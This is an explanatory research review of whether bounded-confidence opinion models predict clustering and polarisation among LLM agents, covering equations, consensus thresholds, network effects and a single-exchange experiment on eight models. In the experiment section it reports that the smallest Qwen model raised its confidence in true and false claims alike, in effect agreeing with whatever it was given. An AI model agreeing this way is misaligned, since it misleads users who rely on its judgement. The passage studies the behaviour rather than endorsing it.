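# Do bounded-confidence models predict how populations of LLM agents form opinion clusters and polarise?

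## What is a bounded-confidence model, and what is a population of LLM agents?

Bounded-confidence models are mathematical models of how opinions change when people influence one another. Each person's opinion is represented by a number, and two people influence each other only if their numbers are close. Since the late 1990s, researchers have used this rule to predict when groups of people reach agreement and when they split into camps. Large language models (LLMs), the text-generating programs behind chatbots, now also talk to one another. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) reports about 185,000 active agents on Moltbook, a Reddit-style site where only AI agents post. The question is whether the bounded-confidence rule also holds for populations of LLM agents.

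Some researchers use such agents as stand-ins for people, to simulate what might happen on a social network. Others study the agents for their own sake. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* that societies of AI agents are a distinct object of science and more than imitations of human ones. A rule with one or two parameters would let both groups forecast the agents' opinions with little computation. But if the agents followed the rule, that would not by itself show that they behave like people, because the evidence that people follow it is thin. Castellano, Fortunato and Loreto (2007) complained in their review of the field, *Statistical physics of social dynamics*, that most models of this kind rested on vague plausibility arguments with no direct link to measurements.

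### Agents and networks

In these models, an agent is anything that holds an opinion and can change it. A network consists of agents and the ties between them. A tie joins two agents who can influence each other, which makes them neighbours. The mean degree is the average number of neighbours per agent. If 100 agents can all talk to each other, the mean degree is 99. On a large square grid, where each agent talks only to the agents to its north, south, east and west, it is close to 4.

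### The Deffuant rule

The best-known bounded-confidence model comes from *Mixing beliefs among interacting agents* (Deffuant, Neau and colleagues, 2000). Most opinion models of the time allowed only two opinions, such as yes and no, and tended to end with everybody on the same side. Deffuant and colleagues wanted to know what happens when opinions vary by degree, as positions between the political left and right do. They gave each agent a random opinion between 0 and 1 and repeated one step many thousands of times.

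The step begins with a random pair of neighbours, i and j, whose opinions at time t are xᵢ(t) and xⱼ(t). If |xᵢ(t) − xⱼ(t)| is at most ε, the confidence bound, each agent moves a share μ of the gap towards the other:

xᵢ(t+1) = xᵢ(t) + μ [xⱼ(t) − xᵢ(t)]

xⱼ(t+1) = xⱼ(t) + μ [xᵢ(t) − xⱼ(t)]

If the gap is wider than ε, nothing happens. The convergence parameter μ lies between 0 and 1/2. (Some papers require the gap to be strictly smaller than ε. With opinions that can take any value between 0 and 1, a gap of exactly ε almost never occurs, so the choice hardly matters.)

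Suppose ε is 0.3. Agents with opinions at 0.4 and 0.6 differ by less than ε, so they compromise. If μ is 1/2, they both move to 0.5, and if μ is 0.1, they move to 0.42 and 0.58. Agents at 0.2 and 0.7 differ by more than ε, so neither changes its opinion. Deffuant and colleagues reasoned that people so far apart "do not even bother to discuss", perhaps because they fail to understand each other, have conflicting interests or feel social pressure.

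In their first version, any two agents could meet. They also ran the rule on a square grid, and later work has applied it to other networks. Models on networks differ slightly in how they choose a pair. *A Bounded-Confidence Model of Opinion Dynamics with Adaptive Interaction Probabilities* (2026) picks a tie at random, so an agent with ten ties is in ten times as many meetings as an agent with one. Castellano and colleagues pick an agent first and then one of its neighbours, so every agent has the same chance of starting a meeting.

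Opinions settle once all neighbours either agree or differ by more than ε. Deffuant and colleagues found that with a high bound, opinions converge near the population's average, while a low bound leaves several clusters whose members agree with each other and no longer influence anyone outside. One cluster is called consensus, two polarisation, and three or more fragmentation, as in *An Adaptive Bounded-Confidence Model of Opinion Dynamics on Networks* (2021). Polarisation in this sense does not require extreme views, so a population with half its members at 0.3 and half at 0.7 is polarised.

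### The Hegselmann–Krause rule

Hegselmann and Krause, in *Opinion Dynamics and Bounded Confidence Models, Analysis, and Simulation* (2002), keep the confidence bound and replace the meeting of two with a meeting of everybody. At each step, every agent takes the plain average of all opinions within ε of its own, its own included:

xᵢ(t+1) = (1/nᵢ) Σⱼ xⱼ(t), summed over every j with |xᵢ(t) − xⱼ(t)| ≤ ε

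Here nᵢ is the number of opinions in the average. All agents update at once. On a network, the sum covers only the agent and its neighbours. The model has no μ, so ε is its only parameter.

The Hegselmann–Krause and Deffuant rules can lead to different outcomes from the same starting opinions and the same bound. Suppose three agents hold opinions of 0.2, 0.45 and 0.7, all of them can interact, and ε is 0.3. The outer two are too far apart to influence each other, but the middle one is within reach of both. Under Hegselmann–Krause, the middle agent averages all three opinions and stays at 0.45, while the outer agents move to 0.325 and 0.575. All three are now within 0.3 of each other, so they reach consensus at 0.45 in the next step. Under Deffuant with μ at 1/2, agents interact in pairs, so the middle agent must meet one of the others first. If it meets the left one, both move to 0.325, which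 leaves the right one 0.375 away and permanently out of range. If it meets the right one, the left one is permanently out of range instead.

Castellano and colleagues consider the Deffuant rule suitable for large populations in which people meet in pairs or small groups, and the Hegselmann–Krause rule for formal meetings.

### Two models without a confidence bound

Bounded confidence was an answer to an older puzzle. In the model that bears the name of the statistician Morris DeGroot, who published it in 1974, each agent repeatedly takes a weighted average of all opinions:

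xᵢ(t+1) = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t)

The weight wᵢⱼ is the importance that agent i gives to agent j. Weights are never negative, each agent's weights add up to 1, and they stay the same as opinions change. Such a group nearly always agrees in the end. Hegselmann and Krause show that it reaches consensus from any starting opinions if every two agents both give some weight to a common third agent. This makes lasting disagreement hard to explain, and they quote Robert Abelson, who wondered in 1964 "what on earth one must assume" to get a divided community out of a model. Their own rule differs from DeGroot's only in that the weights depend on the opinions and fall to zero when two opinions are more than ε apart.

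Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen found a different way out. In their model agents average as in DeGroot's, but each also feels a pull back to its own first opinion:

xᵢ(t+1) = gᵢ xᵢ(0) + (1 − gᵢ) Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t)

gᵢ, which ranges from 0 to 1, measures how stubborn agent i is. If it is 0 for every agent, the model reduces to DeGroot's. In an example from Friedkin and Johnsen that Hegselmann and Krause repeat, four agents start with opinions of 25, 25, 75 and 85, on a scale wider than 0 to 1, and settle at 60, 60, 75 and 75.

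The final opinions of a population that stays divided may therefore not be enough to tell which kind of rule it follows. Single updates show the difference, because a Friedkin–Johnsen agent is still pulled towards a neighbour at the far end of the scale, more strongly the wider the gap, while a bounded-confidence agent does not respond to that neighbour.

### Populations of LLM agents

An LLM agent is a language model that has its own prompt (its written instructions), reads other agents' messages and writes its own. The prompt often includes a persona, such as an age, an occupation and political views, and many agents also have a memory of earlier exchanges. In most experiments all agents run on the same underlying model, so they differ only in their prompts and in what they have read. Some experiments mix models. *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation*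 (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts agents built on five models, including DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3, into one discussion.

A large group of LLM agents is a population in the sense used here only if the agents repeatedly read each other's output. Lee and colleagues point out that commercial chatbots serve billions of users but do not form a society, because they do not influence one another over time.

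Each message normally requires a call to a language model, so many controlled experiments use only a few dozen agents. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the much larger AgentSociety simulation covers more than 10,000 agents but controls their behaviour more strictly. The OASIS simulator supports up to a million agents, but some of their actions don't involve a language model and not all agents are always active. We can learn less from such a simulation about how language models influence each other when more of the behaviour comes from a programmer's rules.

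### The usual experiment

In *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026) ran a typical experiment in which LLM agents discussed climate change, vaccines or gun control. Most runs had 30 agents, and some had 60.

1. The researchers generated a random network. A tie from one agent to another meant that the first could see the second's messages.
2. They gave each agent a stance by prompt. There were five, from complete disagreement to complete agreement, in words such as "opposed" or "skeptical". Some runs started with stances spread evenly, others with a polarised or lopsided mix.
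3. They picked an agent at random and showed it a sample of earlier posts by its neighbours.
4. They asked the agent to justify its position to itself, in the light of its first stance and those posts, and then to write a post of its own.
5. A second program turned the post into a number between −1 and 1, by comparing it with one text in favour and one against.
6. Steps 3 to 5 repeated, so that every agent left a track of numbers over time.

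The researchers then looked for the update rule that best reproduced those trajectories and tested it on runs they had held back. A similar study by He and colleagues used a neutral topic to reduce the influence of the models' prior knowledge, and fitted the DeGroot and Friedkin–Johnsen rules.

Some details of this design affect the comparison with theory. Agents read several posts before replying, as in Hegselmann–Krause, but take turns, as in Deffuant. The prompt also reminds each agent of its first stance every time it writes, which could produce Friedkin–Johnsen stubbornness that a different prompt would not. Probine and colleagues acknowledge that their results may depend on this choice. Their opinion scale is twice as long as a scale from 0 to 1, so a gap of 0.6 on theirs corresponds to 0.3 on the shorter one.

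A second type of experiment does without the population and examines one exchange at a time. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, used an agent's credence, the probability it gives to a claim being true, as its opinion. Across eight models and 73,080 exchanges, Dhayalkar varied the agent's own position, the position of a peer and the wording of the peer's message, and recorded the agent's revised position. Dividing the agent's movement by the gap between the two positions gives what Dhayalkar calls the realised weight:

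realised weight = (xᵢ′ − xᵢ) / (xⱼ − xᵢ)

where xᵢ′ is the revised opinion. A value of 0 means that the agent ignored its peer, 1 that it adopted the peer's opinion outright, and a negative value that it moved away. For a Deffuant agent the measurement has a distinctive shape: it equals μ at every gap up to ε and 0 at every gap beyond.

### The assumptions to test

The Deffuant rule makes five assumptions that experiments with LLM agents can check.

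In a bounded-confidence model, an agent consists only of a number that represents its opinion. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) describes the classical models as working on bare numbers, "with no notion of language". An LLM agent has a prompt and a stock of messages, and a researcher has to score its opinion to get a number. Two LLM agents can get the same score for different reasons and then respond differently to the same argument.

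Bounded-confidence models are named for their assumption that agents stop influencing each other once the gap between their opinions is large enough. This is easy to confuse with the weaker assumption that influence only fades as the gap grows. Probine and colleagues also fitted a rule of the weaker kind, in which a neighbour's weight shrinks smoothly in proportion to e^(−γ × gap), where γ sets how fast. Under that rule influence never reaches zero, so distant clusters still influence each other slightly.

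An agent's updated opinion stays between the two opinions, so the realised weight must lie between 0 and 1. In the Deffuant model it cannot exceed 1/2. Hegselmann–Krause and DeGroot agents also never leave the range of the opinions they average, so the distance between the highest and lowest opinion in the population can shrink but never grow. Dhayalkar proves that if an agent can land outside the range by as much as δ, the spread of opinions can widen by 2δ in a single step, and a well-connected network no longer ensures agreement.

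When two agents interact, both move by the same amount. *Opinion formation and distribution in a bounded confidence model on various networks* (2017) derives this from the fact that all agents share the same ε and μ. The pair's average opinion therefore stays the same, and so does the population's, which means the final average equals the starting one. Even a small imbalance can change this. If every exchange raised the population's average by 0.001, a population that began at 0.5 would reach the top of the scale after 500 exchanges. Deffuant and colleagues saw no reason why both agents should be equally open, but assumed it for simplicity. In the usual LLM experiment, only the reader of a message can respond to it at that moment, so the test is whether movements balance out over many exchanges.

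DeGroot's weights are fixed, so they don't depend on what a neighbour's opinion is or how the neighbour expresses it. In a bounded-confidence model, influence depends only on the gap between the two opinions, so wording still has no effect. A peer at 0.6 has the same effect on an agent at 0.4 whether it offers a statistic, an anecdote or a bare assertion, and whether the topic is vaccines or gun control. Dhayalkar argues that if wording does change the effect, two populations with identical ties and identical starting opinions can end up with different opinions, and that no amount of information about the network would be enough to predict the outcome.

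## How many opinion clusters does the model predict?

The number of clusters in the Deffuant model depends mainly on the confidence bound ε. It also depends on the starting opinions, the order of meetings, the network, and whether a single stray agent counts as a cluster.

### An example with four agents

Suppose four agents hold opinions of 0.10, 0.30, 0.55 and 0.90. Any two can meet, ε is 0.3 and μ is 1/2. At the start, the agent at 0.30 is close enough to interact with the agents at 0.10 and 0.55, and no other pair can interact.

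If the agents at 0.10 and 0.30 meet first, they both move to 0.20. The agent at 0.55 is then 0.35 away from them and 0.35 away from the agent at 0.90, so nothing more can change. If the agents at 0.30 and 0.55 meet first, they both move to 0.425. They are then 0.325 above the agent at 0.10 and 0.475 below the agent at 0.90, so nothing more can change. Either order leaves three clusters, though with different members, and keeps the mean at 0.4625.

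Smaller steps can lead to fewer clusters. If μ is 0.1 and the two pairs take turns, the lowest three agents have opinions of about 0.17, 0.32 and 0.46 after eight meetings. All three are now within 0.3 of each other, so they will converge at 0.317, leaving only two clusters. *Opinion dynamics* (Starnini, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) describes the same effect in large populations. When μ is small, agents with intermediate opinions keep them for longer and draw in others who would otherwise get stuck near the ends of the scale. For a broad range of μ, however, the number of clusters depends mainly on ε.

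### Why clusters form in a large population

If opinions start out evenly spread, clusters form because the scale has ends. An agent in the middle has as many agents within reach above it as below it, so its moves cancel out on average, but an agent at 0 can only move up.

We can calculate what happens next if everybody can meet and μ is 1/2. Lorenz (2007), in *Continuous Opinion Dynamics under Bounded Confidence*, describes the population by a density P(x), which says how crowded the scale is at opinion x. It changes at this rate:

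rate of change of P(x) = 4 ∫ P(y) P(2x − y) dy − 2 P(x) ∫ P(y) dy

The first term integrates over every y within ε/2 of x and counts the agents who arrive at x. Agents at y and 2x − y have x as their midpoint, so they move there when they meet. The second term integrates over every y within ε of x and counts the agents who leave x because they meet an agent at y.

The density P starts at 1 everywhere between 0 and 1. Far from the ends, the rates at which agents arrive and leave both equal 4ε and cancel. At x = 0, agents leave at a rate of 2ε and none arrive, because no two agents have their midpoint there. At first, the density falls between x = 0 and x = ε/3 and rises between x = ε/3 and x = ε, fastest at x = ε/2. With a bound of ε = 0.12, agents begin to pile up around 0.06.

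This pile then attracts agents from further up the scale, and they leave a thinly populated stretch behind. Agents just beyond that stretch now have more company above than below, so the stretch acts like a new end of the scale, and a second pile forms further in. The same happens from the top down. Once neighbouring piles are more than ε apart, each contracts to a single opinion. Ben-Naim, Krapivsky and Redner followed this process numerically in *Bifurcations and Patterns in Compromise Processes*, and a run equivalent to a bound of 0.116 led to four large clusters.

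### The rule of thumb

Early simulations of the model led to the estimate that the number of large clusters is about 1/(2ε), rounded down. Castellano and colleagues explain that no other cluster can survive within ε on either side of a cluster, so each one takes up 2ε of the opinion range. Strictly, this argument allows almost twice as many clusters, because neighbouring clusters only have to be slightly more than ε apart. In practice they end up further apart, because each cluster collects agents from both sides. Ben-Naim and colleagues found that neighbouring large clusters settle about 2.155 × ε apart when ε is small, which gives about 0.46/ε clusters. For ε = 0.05, this is nine clusters, compared with ten from the earlier estimate.

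The rule also works fairly well at higher bounds. In simulations with 1,000 agents, *The charm of independent voters* (2025) finds three clusters at a bound of 0.15 and typically two between 0.18 and 0.27. The rule matches these results up to 0.25, but between 0.25 and 0.27 it gives one cluster instead of the typical two.

The prediction of one cluster fails for the four agents above, who end in three. Four agents leave gaps on the opinion scale that a large population would fill. LLM experiments with 30 or 60 agents fall between these two cases. Lorenz notes that the density calculation gives the typical pattern even for small populations, but that a single run often departs from it. A fair test therefore needs many runs with different starting opinions.

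### Two thresholds for consensus

The minimum ε for consensus in the Deffuant model is about 0.26 in some papers and 0.5 in others, depending on whether very small clusters are counted.

In the calculations of Ben-Naim and colleagues, everyone ends in one cluster if ε is above 0.5. Just below 0.5, two tiny clusters appear near the ends of the scale. The central cluster splits into two large ones when ε falls to 0.267. At 0.222 a tiny cluster appears between them, but it grows to full size only at lower ε, which fits the simulations that still show two clusters at 0.18. The sequence then repeats, with more tiny clusters appearing at 0.152 and the central cluster splitting again at 0.123.

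The model regularly produces the tiny clusters. At low confidence bounds, a typical one has about one member for every 7,000 in a large cluster, and those nearest the ends of the opinion scale are about ten times bigger. An experiment with 30 LLM agents is far too small to show them reliably, though a few agents may end up outside the large clusters by chance.

Fortunato, in *Universality of the Threshold for Complete Consensus for the Opinion Dynamics*, counted a run as consensus only if every agent ended up in the same cluster. With 10,000 agents who could all meet, this almost never happened at bounds up to about 0.46 and always happened above 0.5. Just below 0.5, one cluster contained all but a few agents, or even all but one. The threshold was also 0.5 on square grids, random networks and scale-free networks (where a few agents have very many ties and most have few).

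Fortunato gives a simple reason why agents reach consensus when the bound ε is above 0.5. Agents near 0 can interact with others up to ε, so they gather around ε/2. Agents near 1 gather around 1 − ε/2. These two groups are 1 − ε apart, which is less than ε when ε is above 0.5, so they merge in the centre. Nobody is more than 0.5 from the centre, so the central cluster can then attract everyone who is left. With a bound of 0.45, an agent still at 0.03 when the others have gathered at 0.5 can never join them, because it is 0.47 away.

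The lower threshold is the relevant one for judging whether a population polarises, because a single dissenter is not a second camp.

### What mathematicians have proved

Fortunato's argument is not a proof, but Lanchier proved in 2011 that the threshold is exactly 0.5 on an infinite line, where each agent interacts only with its two neighbours. *Further results on consensus formation in the Deffuant model* (Häggström and Hirscher, 2013) explains and extends this result. Above the threshold, all opinions converge to 0.5, whatever the value of μ, and below it, the line breaks into infinitely many finite clusters.

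A break occurs where an agent near 0 or 1 sits between two neighbours whose opinions stay close to 0.5. The right neighbour's opinion stays close to 0.5 if the starting opinions to its right average about 0.5, no matter how many of them we include, and the same holds for the left neighbour and the opinions to its left. This arrangement is rare, but it occurs infinitely often on an infinite line.

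A stray agent therefore matters much more on a line, because it cuts off everyone on its left from everyone on its right. In a population where everybody can meet, the rest can still agree without it.

Häggström and Hirscher also give the threshold on the line for other starting opinions. If these range from a to b with a mean of m, the threshold is the largest of m − a, b − m and the width of any gap in opinions around the mean. For a lopsided population with opinions from 0 to 1 and a mean of 0.7, the threshold is 0.7. If half the agents start between 0 and 0.2 and the other half between 0.8 and 1, the threshold is 0.6, the width of the gap. Some LLM experiments start with lopsided or polarised opinions, so the usual thresholds for evenly spread opinions do not apply to them.

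Less is certain for other networks. On infinite grids with two or more dimensions, Häggström and Hirscher proved agreement only for bounds above 0.75. In a finite population, consensus can fail even if the bound ε is close to 1, because some agents might happen to start near 0 and all the others near 1. Li (2021) proves in *Mixed Deffuant Dynamics* that with evenly spread starting opinions the chance of consensus is at least (4ε − 3)/(4ε − 2), whatever the size and shape of the network. This guarantee is weak, giving 37.5% at a bound of 0.9 and only 50% at a bound of 1, where consensus is certain because all neighbours can influence each other.

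### The Hegselmann–Krause rule

Under the Hegselmann–Krause rule, in which agents average all opinions within their confidence bound, a population where everybody can meet needs a bound of only about 0.2 to reach consensus. Lorenz puts the threshold at 0.19 and cites an earlier calculation that put it at 0.22. At a bound of 0.24, this rule predicts consensus while the Deffuant rule predicts two large clusters. Researchers therefore have no single bounded-confidence prediction to test on LLM agents that read several posts at a time but take turns to write.

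Lowering the bound also does not always produce more clusters under this rule. Lorenz found that the population polarises when the bound is just below the threshold, but very slowly reaches consensus again over a range of even lower bounds.

On networks, Castellano and colleagues give a consensus threshold of about 0.2 if the mean degree grows with the population, and 0.5 if it stays constant. *Nonmonotonic consensus transitions in bounded-confidence dynamics on unbiased networks* (2025) also reports that sparse networks may need a bound of up to 0.5. But it states that large scale-free networks can reach consensus with arbitrarily small bounds, because some agents are likely to bridge clusters. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, since a scale-free network can grow while its mean degree stays constant, and the first account would then give a threshold of 0.5.

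### Fixed networks

Kozma and Barrat (2007), in *Consensus formation on adaptive networks*, ran the Deffuant rule with μ = 1/2 on random networks with a mean degree of 10, averaging the results over 100 networks. At a bound of about 0.256, the largest cluster shrank abruptly from nearly the whole population to about half of it. This is close to the bound of 0.267 for populations in which everybody can meet, so limiting the number of neighbours hardly changes the bound at which two large camps form.

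The network changes how many agents belong to neither camp, because an agent may have no ties to the peers who share its views. If an agent has k neighbours and its opinion is not near an end of the scale, the chance that none of them starts within its confidence bound ε is (1 − 2ε)ᵏ. With a bound of 0.1, that is 51% for an agent with three neighbours and 11% for an agent with ten. Some of these agents come within the bound of a neighbour later, as their neighbours' opinions move, but others never do. Castellano and colleagues report that on scale-free networks agents with few ties often keep their first opinion forever, and that the number of surviving opinions grows in proportion to the population.

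| Bound ε | Everybody can meet | Random network, mean degree 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5 | One cluster | One cluster |
| About 0.26 to 0.5 | One large cluster, perhaps a few strays | One large cluster and many small ones |
| About 0.05 to 0.26 | Two or more large clusters | Two or more large clusters, and small ones in proportion to the population |
| Below about 0.05 | Nine or more large clusters | Small groups and single agents only |

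As ε falls towards 0.256, the number of small clusters temporarily decreases. Kozma and Barrat attribute this to the growth of a second large cluster. With two large clusters at different opinions, more agents are within reach of a large cluster, so fewer remain isolated.

The large clusters disappear at very low bounds because agents run out of neighbours to talk to. With evenly spread opinions, the chance that a given neighbour is within ε, above or below, is 2ε. An agent with k̄ neighbours can therefore interact with 2εk̄ of them on average. A large cluster needs long chains of agents who can influence each other, and these chains die out unless each agent has more than one such neighbour:

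2εk̄ > 1, or ε > 1/(2k̄)

For a mean degree of 10, the network breaks down at a confidence bound of about 0.05. Kozma and Barrat varied the mean degree and found that the breakdown point is inversely proportional to it. On very large scale-free networks, the breakdown point shrinks towards zero.

This lower threshold could matter more than the others in an LLM experiment with a sparse network. If each agent has two neighbours on average, the formula gives a threshold of 0.25, so the population would split into small groups at about the confidence bound where we would otherwise expect two camps.

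### Counting clusters on a network

When every agent can meet every other, two clusters always end up more than ε apart, but on a network they can be much closer. Suppose three agents sit in a row with opinions of 0.50, 0.95 and 0.52, and ε is 0.3. The outer two nearly agree, but they have no tie to each other and both are more than ε from the agent between them, so no agent ever changes its opinion. Judged by opinions alone, there are two clusters. Kozma and Barrat would count three, because they require a chain of ties between agents with similar opinions. *A Bounded-Confidence Model of Opinion Dynamics with Adaptive Interaction Probabilities* also requires the members of a final cluster to be connected, and notes that separate groups are extremely unlikely to converge to exactly the same opinion. LLM studies that count peaks in a histogram of opinions will find fewer clusters than these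 papers do.

The choice of method may also have affected the results of *Opinion formation and distribution in a bounded confidence model on various networks*, in which Meng, Van Gorder and Porter simulated up to 1,000 agents on many types of network. When any two agents could meet, they found consensus at confidence bounds of 0.5 and above, one to four clusters between 0.2 and 0.4, and at least five at 0.1 in populations of 200 or more. On prism networks, which consist of two rings with ties between facing agents, populations of 100 or more reached consensus at bounds of 0.5 and above and mostly formed two clusters at lower bounds.

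On square grids with bounds below 0.5, most of their runs had not settled after a billion steps. But they counted a run as settled only if all groups were at least ε apart in opinion, and the row of three agents above would never meet that criterion. They also report consensus on single rings of 100 to 700 agents at every bound they tried. This is hard to reconcile with Lanchier's theorem, because a long ring should break up at low bounds much as a line does. The ring result needs an independent check.

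### If distant agents still have a little influence

All these clusters depend on influence stopping completely at ε. Kozma and Barrat also tried a softer rule. Agents within ε of each other always meet in the middle, as before, but agents further apart also do so with a small probability:

p = e^(1 − gap/ε)

If ε is 0.1, two agents who are 0.5 apart compromise in about one of every 55 meetings, and two who are 0.8 apart in about one of every 1,100. With this small change, any fixed network that connects all agents, directly or through others, always reaches consensus instead of splitting into clusters. A lower ε only makes consensus take longer.

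This is because each compromise leaves the mean opinion unchanged and reduces the sum of squared distances from it by half the squared gap between the two agents' opinions. Any two neighbours who disagree will eventually compromise, so this sum keeps shrinking until no disagreement is left.

*On evolving network models and their influence on opinion formation* (2023) proves a similar result for a model in which agents move continuously towards their neighbours. Consensus follows from any starting opinions under three conditions: the network is connected, influence runs both ways along each tie, and its strength stays above a fixed positive minimum at all distances. LLM experiments can violate the second condition, because one agent may see another's posts without the reverse being true. Two agents who read nobody would never agree under any of these rules. The result also requires a fixed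 network, since agents who can cut ties may separate permanently even under the soft rule.

Whether the threshold is sharp or soft matters for LLM agents because nothing in a language model obviously switches influence off at a certain distance between opinions. If influence only weakens with distance, the theory predicts that clusters on a fixed, connected network with two-way ties are temporary, though they may still outlast the experiment. For example, if two clusters are 0.5 apart under the soft rule with an ε of 0.05, only about one in 8,100 meetings between their members leads to a compromise, so a run with 30 agents and a few hundred posts would probably look like stable polarisation. This may explain why simulations with smoother bounds gave results quite similar to those with sharp ones, as Lorenz reports. To tell a soft threshold from a sharp one, researchers need to check whether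 the clusters are still moving towards each other, or measure how single agents respond to distant opinions.

### Unequal and changing bounds

The results so far assume that all agents have the same bound. Lorenz describes a simulation with 192 closed-minded agents, whose bound was 0.2, and eight open-minded ones, whose bound was 0.4. Two large clusters formed at first, as we would expect from the majority's bound, but the population eventually reached consensus. Even a mix of agents with bounds of 0.11 and 0.22 can reach consensus, although either bound alone would leave the population divided. A discussion between agents built on different language models could be a mix of this kind.

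When two agents have different confidence bounds, one may move while the other does not. The population's mean opinion can then change, and the final consensus can be far from the starting average. Some models of extremism rely on this effect.

Bounds can also change as agents interact. *Bounded-Confidence Models of Opinion Dynamics with Adaptive Confidence Bounds* (Li, Luo and Porter, 2023) gives each pair of neighbours its own bound, which rises when they compromise and falls when they fail to. Across a variety of networks, this led to fewer large clusters than a fixed bound, but opinions took longer to settle.

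Hirscher (2016), in *Overly determined agents prevent consensus in a generalized Deffuant model*, keeps the bound fixed and lets agents differ in how sure they are of their opinions. Each opinion is a probability distribution over the scale, and two agents influence each other only if their distributions overlap enough. An extremely sure agent has a very narrow distribution, which overlaps little with anyone else's even in the middle of the scale. If agents can start out arbitrarily sure, an infinite line of agents never reaches consensus at any bound below 1.

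## Do language models ignore opinions far from their own?

The simplest test of a confidence bound is to show a language model one other opinion at a time and vary its distance from the model's own. If the Deffuant rule holds, the model closes the same share of every gap up to the bound ε and doesn't respond to wider gaps. Experiments with single exchanges have not found such a cut-off, but the published results of the largest one leave out the figures needed to tell whether there is one.

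### How to measure one exchange

Dhayalkar had eight open models, with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, judge 45 claims. Fifteen were true ("Octopuses have three hearts"), 15 were common myths ("Bats are blind"), and 15 had no settled answer, such as whether humans will land on Mars before 2040.

In each exchange, a short chat, Dhayalkar set the agent's opinion by asking the model how confident it was that a claim was true and then supplying an answer as if the model had already given it. Dhayalkar then gave the model a peer's estimate and asked it to update its own. The agent's opinion and the peer's each took seven values, from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.15. The experiment covered all 49 combinations for every claim, with four wordings of the peer's message: neutral, certain, unsure, and neutral but long-winded. In a control condition without a peer, Dhayalkar only asked the model to reconsider.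 This gave 9,135 measurements per model and 73,080 in total.

The models did not write out their updated answers. Dhayalkar read off the probability p(k) that the model gave to each two-digit answer k, from 00 to 99, and calculated the average:

xᵢ′ = (1/99) Σₖ k · p(k)

A model that gives a probability of 70% to the answer "60" and 30% to "80" gets an opinion of 66/99, or 0.67. Averaging the answers this way avoids random variation between them, but it can also hide how a model responds to distant opinions. A model that would stay at 20 half the time and switch to 80 the other half gets an opinion of 0.51, the same as a model that always answers 50. An agent that only occasionally accepts a distant opinion, as in Kozma and Barrat's soft rule, would therefore look like an agent that always moves a little.

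The realised weight is the share of the gap that the agent closes. For an agent at 0.35 whose peer is at 0.65, the gap is 0.30, and the possible responses look like this:

| New opinion | Realised weight | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.15 / 0.30 = 0.5 | The agent averages the two opinions |
| 0.35 | 0 / 0.30 = 0 | The agent ignores its peer |
| 0.80 | 0.45 / 0.30 = 1.5 | The agent overshoots its peer |
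| 0.20 | −0.15 / 0.30 = −0.5 | The agent moves away from its peer |

A bounded-confidence agent either averages its opinion with another or ignores the other opinion. The weight is the agent's change in opinion divided by the gap between the two opinions, so it becomes unreliable when the gap is small, because even a tiny change can then give a huge number. Dhayalkar therefore calculated it only for gaps of at least 0.30, which left 5,040 measurements per model.

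### Overshooting and moving away

In all eight models, an agent's new opinion often fell outside the range between its old opinion and its peer's, which cannot happen with a bounded-confidence agent. The second column of the table shows how often this happened. The third column counts only the cases that went against the model's drift, the direction its opinion moved in the control condition. The last column shows how often the agent moved away from its peer.

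| Model | Left the range | Left it against the drift | Moved away from peer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 68.3% | 38.0% | 21.9% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 46.9% | 10.2% | 18.6% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 22.3% | 8.5% | 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 38.1% | 12.7% | 21.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34.0% | 8.0% | 13.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 38.0% | 4.9% | 24.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.4% | 3.7% | 14.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 35.2% | 8.5% | 4.7% |

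The difference between the second and third columns suggests that most of these departures have little to do with the peer. The figure falls to between 4% and 13% for seven of the eight models, but not for the smallest. The second column also includes the one in seven exchanges in which the agent and its peer had the same opinion. The range is then a single point, so any movement takes the agent outside it.

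Dhayalkar interprets the last column as active repulsion, but the figures don't account for drift from the agent's first opinion, which the prompt assigned. Suppose the prompt assigns a model an opinion of 0.35 on whether water expands when it freezes. The model's training favours the correct answer, so it would move to 0.80 if asked to reconsider without seeing a peer's opinion. If it sees a peer's opinion of 0.05 and moves only to 0.60, the realised weight is (0.60 − 0.35) / (0.05 − 0.35), or −0.83. This counts as moving away from the peer, even though the peer's influence lowered the model's final opinion by 0.20.

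A fairer measure would count the model's shift from the opinion it reaches without a peer. In this example, the model closes 0.20 of the 0.75 gap between 0.80 and 0.05, which gives a weight of 0.27. Dhayalkar's data would allow this correction, because the control condition covers every claim and starting opinion. Without it, we don't know how much of the apparent repulsion is real.

Exchanges also changed the average of the two opinions, which the Deffuant rule keeps constant. Dhayalkar found that when both agents heard each other, this average changed by 0.07 to 0.25, depending on the model. With the smallest Qwen model, it rose by about the same amount on true claims (0.23) as on false ones (0.25), so the model was agreeing with whatever claim it was given. With Llama, the average rose by 0.19 on true claims and fell by 0.09 on false ones.

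### The missing breakdown by distance

None of these results shows whether influence stops at some distance. Dhayalkar argues that bounded confidence cannot fix the classical theory, because it changes only which opinions an agent averages and still keeps every update within their range. This is a good argument against the exact Deffuant rule, but a model could drift and also ignore peers whose opinions are far from its own, and a population of such agents might still split into clusters.

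The direct test would be to calculate the average weight separately for each gap on the grid, from 0.15 to 0.90 in steps of 0.15. With a confidence bound of 0.4, for example, the weight should be the same at 0.15 and 0.30, and zero from 0.45 onwards. Dhayalkar pools the weights for all gaps of 0.30 or more, and breaks them down by model and wording but not by distance.

Such a breakdown would be useful for predicting clusters even with a coarse grid. If influence were still present at a gap of 0.30 and absent at 0.45, the bound would be high enough for the Deffuant model to predict one large cluster in a big, evenly spread population. If influence disappeared between 0.15 and 0.30, the model would predict one to three large clusters.

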